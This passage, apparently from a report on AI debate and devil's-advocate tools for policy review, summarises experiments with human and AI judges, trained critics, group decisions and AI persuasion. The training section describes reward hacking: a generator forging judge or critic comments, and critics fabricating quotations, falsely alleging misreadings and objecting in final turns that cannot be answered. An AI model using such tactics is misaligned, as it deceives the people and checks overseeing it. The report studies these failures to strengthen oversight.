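Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, held human judges to this tougher standard. They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. In the factual-knowledge data, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to right answers, compared with 5.6 in those that led to wrong answers, and people did best when they did not talk to the model at all.

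Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. A team that does this can outperform both of its members even if the person never catches a mistake by the model. The data fit that explanation, but hard questions could also have caused both longer conversations and more errors. The pattern did not appear in a second task, which was about stories that participants had no time to read in full, so they had little knowledge of their own to use.

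A council that relied on the same strategy would catch a bad clause about roads if one of its members was an engineer, but it would learn nothing about clauses outside its members' experience, where it most needs an advocate.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the smaller one, 192 people answered questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an older model that was right 75% of the time by itself. People who chatted with it scored 69%. Those who also read one AI-written argument for each possible answer scored 73%, no better than if they had accepted all the model's answers.

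The main experiment is closer to giving judges an advocate's list of flags. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. That half scored 73% and the other half 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

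Doing research made people trust GPT-4's answer more, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. One reason may be that the suggestions they were given were poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions would have pointed a non-expert towards the right answer.

This matters for the bill with 200 clauses, where the advocate raised about ten false alarms for three riders. A reviewer who investigates ten flagged clauses and finds nothing wrong loses time and may also trust the whole draft more than before, including the riders the advocate missed.

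The results do not contradict the gains Carro and Rahman found, because Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several rounds. Their participants also had a helper that was usually right, which left less room for improvement. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges did better than showing the judges a leading model's own answer.

Counting right answers understates an advocate's value. If one clause in a hundred is a rider, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and lets every rider through. A fair test would give more weight to the most harmful mistakes.

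### Replacing the human judge

A city short of time might let another AI model read the arguments and recommend a verdict. Carro and colleagues tried this with the same set of debates. This table shows the percentage of right answers for six of the models they used as judges:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
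| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be misled by it. A newly drafted ordinance would not be in any model's training data, so it is hard to say whether debate would help or hurt models on policy.

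To imitate misinformed people, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold the wrong general belief. Debate then made GPT-5.2's score even worse, from 16.7% to 5.6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. They had told the models both to stay in character and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so the results may reflect how each model resolves conflicting instructions more than how it weighs arguments.

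The order of the arguments strongly affected small models' verdicts. When Gemma wasn't instructed to hold a belief, it was right 67.7% of the time if the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% if it came second. Anyone who uses an AI judge could run each debate in both orders and ignore verdicts that change.

Panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges did no better than panels of three, and making a panel of three reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues had also given those judges varied personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

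Rahman and colleagues are more optimistic about AI judges. When they gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, it scored up to 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for the humans. Without those personas, it scored 69.8%. The two papers use different subjects, debaters and ways of giving a model a belief, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Such mixed evidence gives a council little reason to let an AI judge decide for it.

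### How legislators differ from these judges

Each experiment has some features of policy review, but none has all of them.

| Experiment | Features it shares with policy review | Features it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, Khan | Advisers know a text that the judge has not read | A judge who can look things up |
| Carro | Unfamiliar subjects, wrong beliefs, group discussion | Documents to check, loyalties, a fallback if the judge says no |
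| Rahman | Strong opinions, cited sources, questions from the judge | Time for research, group decisions |
| Liu | Manipulative arguments, a small reward for being right | Access to the source, replies to the manipulation |
| Recchia | Legal questions, research time, an AI that is usually right | Several rounds of argument, expert judges |

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the judge a question and two possible answers, so the judge knew exactly what was in dispute. A reviewer with a 200-clause bill does not know which clause to ask about, and finding it is half of an advocate's job. The experiments test only whether people can weigh the arguments once somebody has found the problem.

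Legislators have more time and help than the judges did. A COVID-19 session took about 11 minutes, while Kingsland's council had two weeks between the draft of its water ordinance and the vote. A city lawyer would probably do better on a question about contract law than a freelancer with 20 minutes and a search engine. Staff could also check the advocate's claims against the city code, which would make some of its tricks useless. But if staff checked every clause this way, the advocate would have less left to find, so it would add most in places like Kingsland, where the city manager was also the lawyer and press officer.

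Legislators also see more than one case, whereas most of the judges in these experiments read a single debate and so could not learn how far to trust the debaters. A council that used the same advocate for a year would find out how many of the advocate's warnings were false. It could learn much less about the riders the advocate missed, unless someone discovered them later.

Legislators have more at stake than the judges in these experiments, which could make their judgments better or worse. A $0.50 bonus gives people little reason to read carefully, and a legislator who will have to defend a bill to voters has a stronger one. But the voters may care about something other than whether the bill is sound. The COVID-19 sceptics improved by about seven points after debate, which suggests that people can accept facts that don't suit their side. However, they faced no penalty for doing so, whereas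 a legislator who votes against their party's bill may lose the party's support at the next election.

A judge in an experiment who accepts an objection gives the matching verdict, because there is nothing else to consider. A council member, however, can agree that clause 8 of an ordinance lets the city sell trip records and still vote for it, out of loyalty or because they think the parking bays it provides are worth it. Scoring that vote as an error would treat a choice between values as a mistake about facts. Researchers could instead ask members what each clause does, before and after they hear the advocate, and score those answers separately from the vote.

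## Experiments with AI judges and trained critics

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use AI models as judges instead. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI models judge 976 debates about computer programs at an estimated cost of $58.

Researchers usually pick a judge that is weaker than the debaters. It can stand in for a person overseeing a more capable AI system, or for an older model supervising a newer one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think developers may well use older models this way. They also warn that a person overseeing a far more capable system might fail in different ways from their judge, because their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data.

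A weak judge is a bit like a council member who could not write a water ordinance but can look up a fee in one. However, people can also know things no model knows, as Kingsland's water superintendent did about its registration fee.

The early results were mixed. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an AI judge that believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it had to. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues, therefore used a judge trained to be better calibrated. More skilled debaters made this judge more accurate, but more skilled consultants did not. The judge could see only the passages of a story that the debaters quoted. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, AI judges could see everything the debaters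 saw, as a council usually can, and debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, or none.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their version of debate, a model called the proposer solves a problem, and a copy of it, called the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution. The two argue for two rounds, and a weaker model then decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution alone.

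The proposer defends its own solution, unlike the consultants who faced human judges, so it defends a wrong one only when it has made a mistake. Unlike an advocate, the critic may agree with the proposer.

The problems came from programming competitions and ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, a model has to infer a rule from a few example grids and produce a new grid with every square right.

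If 74% of the solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be right 74% of the time. To avoid rewarding such a judge, Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and wrong ones. That judge would score about 43 out of 100. The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's score compared with consultancy, and how many problems each model could solve by itself.

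| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Solved by debater / judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |

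The gains on logic are imprecise because there were few puzzles. For the Gemini pair, the true gain could be anywhere from 6 to 23 points. For the last two pairs, a gain of more than about four points is unlikely.

Debate mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. The published error rates imply that the Qwen3.5-35B judge approved about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. Opus 4.5 approved about 70% of the wrong puzzle solutions after consultancy and 47% after debate. Neither judge rejected more correct solutions after debate than after consultancy. This is encouraging for policy review, where the main worry is that people will approve bad clauses.

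### Why debate helped only three judges

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just summarising it.

The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at finding them, but debate helped in only three. In the other two, the judge could classify solutions about as well as the critic on its own, so the critic could add little. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges with the critic's input scored within three points of the critic's score.

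As this explanation predicts, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that the debaters used. The score after debate hardly changed, but the score after consultancy rose from 69 to 81, which cut the advantage from 14 points to about 3.

Part of the original 14-point gain came from instructing the judge to be sceptical of the proposer, which made it reject too many correct programs after consultancy. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat this test on the logic puzzles, so the gains there may also be too high.

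The first condition may be too strict for policy review, because two readers who find the same number of faults can still help each other if they find different ones. A city lawyer might learn something from an AI advocate that is no better overall but notices different problems. In all five pairs, the judge and the debaters came from the same developer, so they may have missed many of the same faults.

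To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a sample of verdicts and record whether the judge had done any of its own checking. When the gpt-oss-20B judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% after debate. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 91% of cases. No person verified these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large to dismiss easily. Council members might similarly read a draft less carefully because they know an advocate has already reviewed it.

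Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters more. The pairs where debate helped were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits five cases.

### A tree that cannot exist

One of the programming problems, "Construct a tree", shows how a good objection works. A tree here is like an organisation chart, with one person at the top and one boss for everyone else. Each person's count includes themselves and everyone below them, and the chart's total is the sum of these counts. The program receives a number of people, *n*, and a total, *s*, and has to draw a chart that matches both or answer "No" if none exists.

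With three people, there are two possible charts. If two people report directly to the top, the counts are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. If the three form a chain, the counts are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. For *n* people, the total is smallest when everyone reports directly to the top. The top person's count is then *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 people has a count of 1, which makes 2*n* − 1.

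The proposer's program answered "No" to low totals only if *s* was less than *n*. Given three people and a total of 3, it drew a chart with a total of 5 instead of answering "No".

Without a critic, the judge approved the program after working through the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then filling a table with ticks. The critic pointed out that the minimum is 2*n* − 1. The judge worked out the minimum again, tried the program on three people and a total of 3, and rejected it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that this did not require the critic to solve the whole problem again or the judge to become an expert programmer.

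An objection to the scooter ordinance could work the same way. A council member only has to read clauses 2 and 3 to see that a bicycle charity would need a permit.

A good objection can still fail to persuade the judge. In one of the gpt-oss debates, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct answer was 1. The critic pointed out that the program failed on this input, but misstated what it printed. The judge then drew up a table that included a special rule for 0 that was not in the program, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Comparing the table with the code would have revealed the mistake.

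### One critique did most of the work

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and the estimated cost fell by between half and three-quarters.

The benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that defended its own solution to the same problem, which made no clear difference to one judge and lowered another's score by 5.6 points.

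The critics in these experiments could accept a good solution, and usually did. An advocate that must object to every draft will raise more bad objections, so a reply from the sponsor would be more useful than these results might suggest.

Even critics who were free to agree sometimes objected to correct solutions. They did so in 0.8% to 1.7% of all logic cases and 3.0% to 10.7% of all code cases. The published counts imply that 3% to 8% of their objections on logic were wrong, as were 15% to 33% of their objections on code.

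The share would be even higher for bills in which riders are rare, because critics would have fewer real faults to find than in this experiment, where between a quarter and two-fifths of the solutions were wrong.

In one case, the critic worked through a correct program but left out a step that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated its faulty working. Elasky and colleagues think invented objections were more common on code because false working looks plausible to a judge who does not run the program. On the logic puzzles, the judge could test a claim against several worked examples.

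Critics missed faults more often than they invented them. They endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions, depending on the pair. In most of the cases reviewed, the critic accepted the proposer's approach and looked for errors only within it. An advocate that took the drafter's purpose clause for granted could miss a rider for the same reason.

### Training a model against a critic

Elasky and colleagues used models that had not been trained to win these debates. Training adds the risk of reward hacking, in which a model rewarded for convincing a judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

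Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. In the baseline, a generator wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes it won. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

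In the debate version, a critic wrote a short response to each solution before the judge voted. If the generator won six of the eight votes, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Kenton and colleagues trained both roles at the same time. They knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded the generator directly for correct answers.

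The baseline generator quickly learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic, although this version had no critic. Thirty per cent of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

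With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for the run with true answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the run with true answers.

The two-point difference is small and comes from only four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues also counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. They put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. On questions without an answer key, a developer could not tell when accuracy had started to fall, and so would not know when to stop training.

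### How critics learned to cheat

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for longer arguments. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. Liu and colleagues found signs of the same preference in people. Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They consider some such restriction necessary with current models, but admit that it can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

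The critic also stopped following its instructions, which described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because it received more reward when the judge rejected one. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also raised minor objections to wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A developer who wants a critic to admit that a draft is sound will therefore have to reward it for doing so.

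When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic began making up quotations and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The judge often accepted these claims. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy achieved with the stronger judge. This helps explain why replies added so little in Elasky's experiments, where the judges who benefited from debate did their own checking and nobody had trained the critics to win. A council with little time to check an advocate's claims should let the sponsor reply.

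Finding a fault is also easier than convincing a judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but made slow progress when its reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect the judge's verdicts were too hard to shift or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

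Wells and colleagues (2026) saw more cheating in a similar experiment. Their critic learned to attack almost every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then condemned it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer respond. The generator's solutions still became more accurate during training.

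Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems in that experiment were too easy for the model, which led the researchers to restrict its reasoning. But the two experiments agree more than they seem to, since Kenton's critic also dominated until it had a word limit.

The result that Wells and colleagues reported might be acceptable to a developer, who trains the system to get a better generator and can discard the judge's verdicts afterwards. But in a council, the verdict determines whether the ordinance passes, so an advocate that led members to reject good ordinances would be harmful even if drafters wrote better ones in response.

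It is also unclear whether training the critic is worth the effort. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the most effective critiques added little. In Kenton's preliminary tests, by contrast, an untrained critic did no better than no critic. Gould and colleagues used only a few dozen questions and did not train a model, so their result is weak evidence against training. Still, a city could reasonably start with an ordinary model and clear instructions, partly because training could give the model practice in deceiving the city's reviewers.

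### Writing objections that a council can check

These experiments suggest that an advocate should begin with one short critique whose claims the reviewer can check. For the data rider in the scooter ordinance, it could write: "Clause 5 makes operators give the city every customer's route. Clause 8 classifies those data as transport records, and section 40 lets the city sell transport records." A council member can check this 27-word critique by reading three passages.

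At that length, a 150-word limit would leave room for about five objections. The advocate would have to choose the most serious ones, but a long bill may contain more than five bad clauses. A limit on each objection would avoid that problem, though the advocate could then overwhelm the council with short objections. A city could combine the two by asking for a one-page critique and putting the remaining objections in an appendix for staff.

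The reviewer must also do some checking. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking judges to name the check that would best distinguish the proposer's view from the critic's. A council could ask its staff to record which passage they checked before accepting or dismissing each objection, though this would be a large burden if there were fifty objections rather than five.

Elasky and colleagues also recommend a trial before using debate on a new kind of problem. A city could plant faults in some old ordinances and compare how many the advocate finds with how many its staff find unaided. It should then give the staff the advocate's objections and see whether they find more. If they don't, the city can read their notes to find out whether the advocate missed the faults or the staff failed to check its claims.

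### Why code and mathematics are easier

A single failed test is enough to show that a program is wrong, but policy questions often have no such test. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Neither they nor Elasky and colleagues have tested debate on such questions.

Code is a favourable setting for debate only when the problem statement is clear. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate made the judge much worse. The judge approved 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. They blame errors in the problems and their tests. An AI-assisted review later flagged faults in 646 of the 1,140 problems, and the most common fault was that a problem had more than one reasonable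 reading.

One problem asked for a series of dates, including both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, and both debaters' programs produced ten. The test expected nine, so it marked both wrong. Elasky and colleagues could correct the wording and remove the few problems they could not repair. A council can clarify an ambiguous clause before it votes, but the sponsor may have left it vague on purpose, to win the support of members who read it differently.

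Mathematics adds a complication because a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Elasky and colleagues saw this in pilot debates and left such problems out of their main experiments. Kenton and colleagues kept them and told the judge to consider only the final answer, so a critic could find a real flaw in the reasoning and still deserve to lose. An advocate faces the same difficulty when a sponsor gives a poor reason for a good clause.

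## Studies of dissent and persuasion in policy decisions

Some policy questions, such as whether a council should provide parking bays for scooters, have no answer key. For such questions, researchers have measured other effects of opposition, such as whether a group thinks of more solutions, whether it drops a failing plan and how far people's opinions move. The results bear on the risk that council members will dismiss an advocate because they know it objects to everything, and on the opposite risk that they will give in to it because it argues better than the sponsor.

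### People appointed to disagree

A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against the option it favours. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of the experiments found that groups decided better with a devil's advocate than when they worked from an expert's recommendation alone. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that more than 20 years of research favours both this technique and dialectical inquiry, in which the opponent proposes a rival plan. The data-centre moratorium that Kingsland eventually adopted was such a plan.

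The psychologist Charlan Nemeth says in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) that she had doubted the devil's advocate technique for years before she first tested it in 1998, on groups of four. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier study in which people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

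Their own experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew agreed with the assigned position, one it knew disagreed, and one whose view it didn't know. Groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than all the others. Groups did worse with a devil's advocate even when they knew the advocate believed the argument, so unconvincing acting can't be the whole explanation. That result is the most awkward one for AI advocates, because their role is always assigned.

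However, Nemeth and colleagues measured how well people thought up solutions, whereas a reviewer mostly has to check a text. Members can read clause 2 of the scooter ordinance and see that it covers bicycle charities, whether or not the objector is sincere. Sincerity probably matters more when the advocate argues that the whole scheme is a mistake, because members then have to decide how seriously to take a judgement they can't check.

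A devil's advocate may also need a group whose members already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports an experiment in which groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several rounds. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced escalation, the habit of sticking with a losing choice, in groups whose members had started with different preferences. Kingsland's council passed its data-centre ordinance 3–0, and if no member had private doubts, an advocate might have had little effect.

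*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, recommends a more demanding exercise. Someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then answers questions about them. The exercise is supposed to work by changing how the writer thinks, so no council member gets that benefit if an AI system writes the pages in 15 seconds. A council could ask one member to write a page of objections before opening the AI's. This would take an hour or two, and that member would come to the meeting ready to press the objections that hold up.

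### AI devil's advocates in groups

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an AI devil's advocate in an early experiment. They had 350 people, in 120 groups, read profiles of criminal defendants and predict whether each would reoffend within two years. Every group also saw the prediction of a separate AI model, which the researchers had deliberately trained on a biased sample. GPT-3.5 argued against that prediction in some groups and against the majority's initial view in others. It either asked three short questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

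Only one of the four versions, a devil's advocate that argued against the AI's prediction and kept replying, made groups significantly more accurate than having no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or six to seven percentage points if groups were right about 60% of the time. This gives some support for having an advocate challenge the AI's draft rather than the council's opinion. But the result barely reached significance (p = 0.047), and with four versions to compare, one such result could easily be luck.

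The gain also came mainly from defendants like those in the AI model's training data. The model did worst on Black defendants with few earlier offences, whom the researchers had left out of that data. It got only 37.5% of those cases right, and a devil's advocate would have been most useful in them. People in the most accurate version also rated their own performance and their teamwork lowest, so a city shouldn't judge an advocate by how much the council enjoys working with it.

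A more recent experiment found a much larger effect from AI help that included a devil's advocate. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member knew some facts that the other two did not, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. Without help, 15 of 46 groups succeeded (32.6%). With an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 succeeded (56.5%), and the result was the same when the AI wrote to each member privately in another 46 groups.

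The facilitator, GPT-5, had no information about the candidates. After each new message, it scored the likely usefulness of summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member or playing devil's advocate, and it intervened only when one of these options scored above 70 out of 100. Playing devil's advocate scored highest when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. An advocate for a council could work the same way, making a strong case against the draft when a committee is unanimous but perhaps not when it is already divided. This would avoid some of the drawbacks of compulsory opposition.

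Still, Córdova and colleagues tested the three kinds of help together, so their results don't show how much, if at all, the devil's advocate contributed. The effect is also hard to translate to a council, because a group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the groups with help were far more likely to vote unanimously. In some of the unaided groups that failed, two of the three members may have chosen the best candidate, which would be enough to carry a vote in a council.

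Both of these tasks had right answers, and Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help with a decision that has none. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, had groups choose whom to promote to team leader, a task closer to politics. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior". In one condition, an AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other, the junior could also send the AI objections privately. The AI reworded these and posted them as its own, mixed in with objections it had generated.

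The counterarguments alone made the discussion more flexible and left people more satisfied. The private channel got juniors to contribute more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. The researchers had expected them to feel safer and more satisfied, since nobody could tell whose objection it was. They did not measure whether the groups made better decisions.

The private channel would appeal to a city. Kingsland's water superintendent might have found it easier to tell a machine that a fee was wrong than to tell his boss. But his objection would carry less weight coming from an advocate that objects to everything, and he would get no credit for spotting the mistake. Lee and colleagues warn that having a machine reword people's dissent could marginalize them further. Letting staff choose whether their names appear would be safer.

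Interviews from a similar experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), suggest why a counterargument can help even if it changes no votes. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But another thought the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI if the outcome would be the same.

### Arguments put to voters

Voters on a ballot measure, like reviewers who cannot amend a proposal, can only accept or reject the finished text. Oregon sends every voting household a pamphlet that includes arguments for and against each measure. Campaigns and private citizens submit the arguments, and the state does not vouch for their accuracy.

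Since 2010, Oregon has also had the Citizens' Initiative Review. About two dozen voters, chosen to resemble the electorate, spend several days on one measure. They question both campaigns and outside experts, then write a one-page statement for the voters' pamphlet. John Gastil and colleagues studied one of the 2010 statements in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018). In an online experiment, reading the statement changed what voters knew about the measure and how they intended to vote. A telephone survey found a consistent link between using the statement and voting choices, though some of its results were mixed. The survey is weaker evidence because people chose whether to read the statement.

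In one of its reviews that year, the panel voted 21 to 3 against a measure that set longer minimum sentences for certain repeat offenders, but the state's voters passed it. A well-informed objection can therefore reach the public without blocking a measure.

The people who wrote the Oregon statement had no assigned side and had heard both campaigns answer questions. So the evidence better supports giving voters or council members a page written after an exchange between opponents than sending them the opponents' own arguments. A city could copy this by having a clerk or a few residents read the AI's objections and the sponsor's reply, then write down which points held up.

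### How far an AI can move opinion

An AI advocate wastes time if nobody listens to it, but could block good policy if it is too persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, compares leading AI models with skilled human persuaders.

People first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them to agree, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many more points agreement rose after the persuasive conversations than after the non-political ones.

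| Persuader | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching that let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations didn't significantly improve their results. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

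The AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and the restriction changed both length and speed, so it is unclear how much each matters. Still, a council could start by limiting length, as Kenton and colleagues did with their critic.

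The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. This counts against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although nobody in these conversations was there to refute false claims.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An objection may still have most of its effect on a council that votes a week after reading it, but the follow-up came too late to show this. Postponing the vote until the effect wears off would be a poor remedy, because members would forget the sound objections too.

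Council members often know more about an issue than online survey participants do, but that knowledge alone is unlikely to protect them from AI persuasion. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

### Two persuasive sides

Each person in these experiments heard only one side, so the experiments can't show whether an advocate's arguments and a sponsor's would cancel out. As a rough example, suppose seven council members rate an ordinance at 30, 40, 48, 53, 60, 70 and 80 out of 100, and each votes for it if their rating is above 50. Suppose also that opposing effects simply subtract, so a 13-point push against the ordinance and an 8-point push in its favour lower every rating by 5 points. The ordinance would then lose 4–3 instead of passing 4–3.

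| Who argues | Change in each rating | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | passes 4–3 |
| AI advocate, no reply | −13 | fails 2–5 |
| AI advocate, reply from a sponsor as good as an elite debater | −5 | fails 3–4 |
| AI advocate with a length limit, same sponsor | −2 | passes 4–3 |
| AI advocate, AI reply of equal strength | 0 | passes 4–3 |

The ordinance is the same in every row, but it fails in the third because the sponsor, although an excellent debater, types too slowly. If the city provides an AI advocate, it should therefore give the sponsor similar AI help or limit the advocate's arguments to a length that a person can answer.

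Real arguments probably don't offset each other so exactly. A reply that exposes one false claim might discredit the whole case, or members might remember the accusation and forget the answer. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, an opponent helped judges keep their right answers, but the questions were factual. Nobody seems to have measured how much two equally strong AI systems offset each other on a policy that people judge by their values.

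Perfect cancellation would not make the arguments useful either. In the last row, the members read two long documents and end up with the same views they started with. The exchange helps them only if it shifts their views by different amounts for good and bad drafts, which depends on somebody checking the arguments.

### Demanding claims that someone can check

The council can defend itself by refusing to consider any claim without a source, an option the people in the persuasion experiments lacked. At five minutes per claim, staff could check 12 claims in an hour and 37 in about three. They could send false claims back and tell council members how many there had been. The sponsor would then answer the remaining claims.

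This works well for riders, because the evidence is nearly always in the text. It works less well for the case against adoption, which also rests on forecasts and values. A council could ask the advocate to label its objections as facts, forecasts or values, and limit forecasts and values to a paragraph each. The labels would be open to dispute, but a sponsor has good reason to challenge a forecast that an advocate presents as a fact.

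A rule against unsupported claims may also lead the advocate to leave out a serious worry it can't prove, such as a suspicion that a contract is tailored to one company. The advocate could instead raise the worry as a question, such as "How many companies could meet this requirement?" The sponsor would then have to find the evidence.

### AI opponents on questions without right answers

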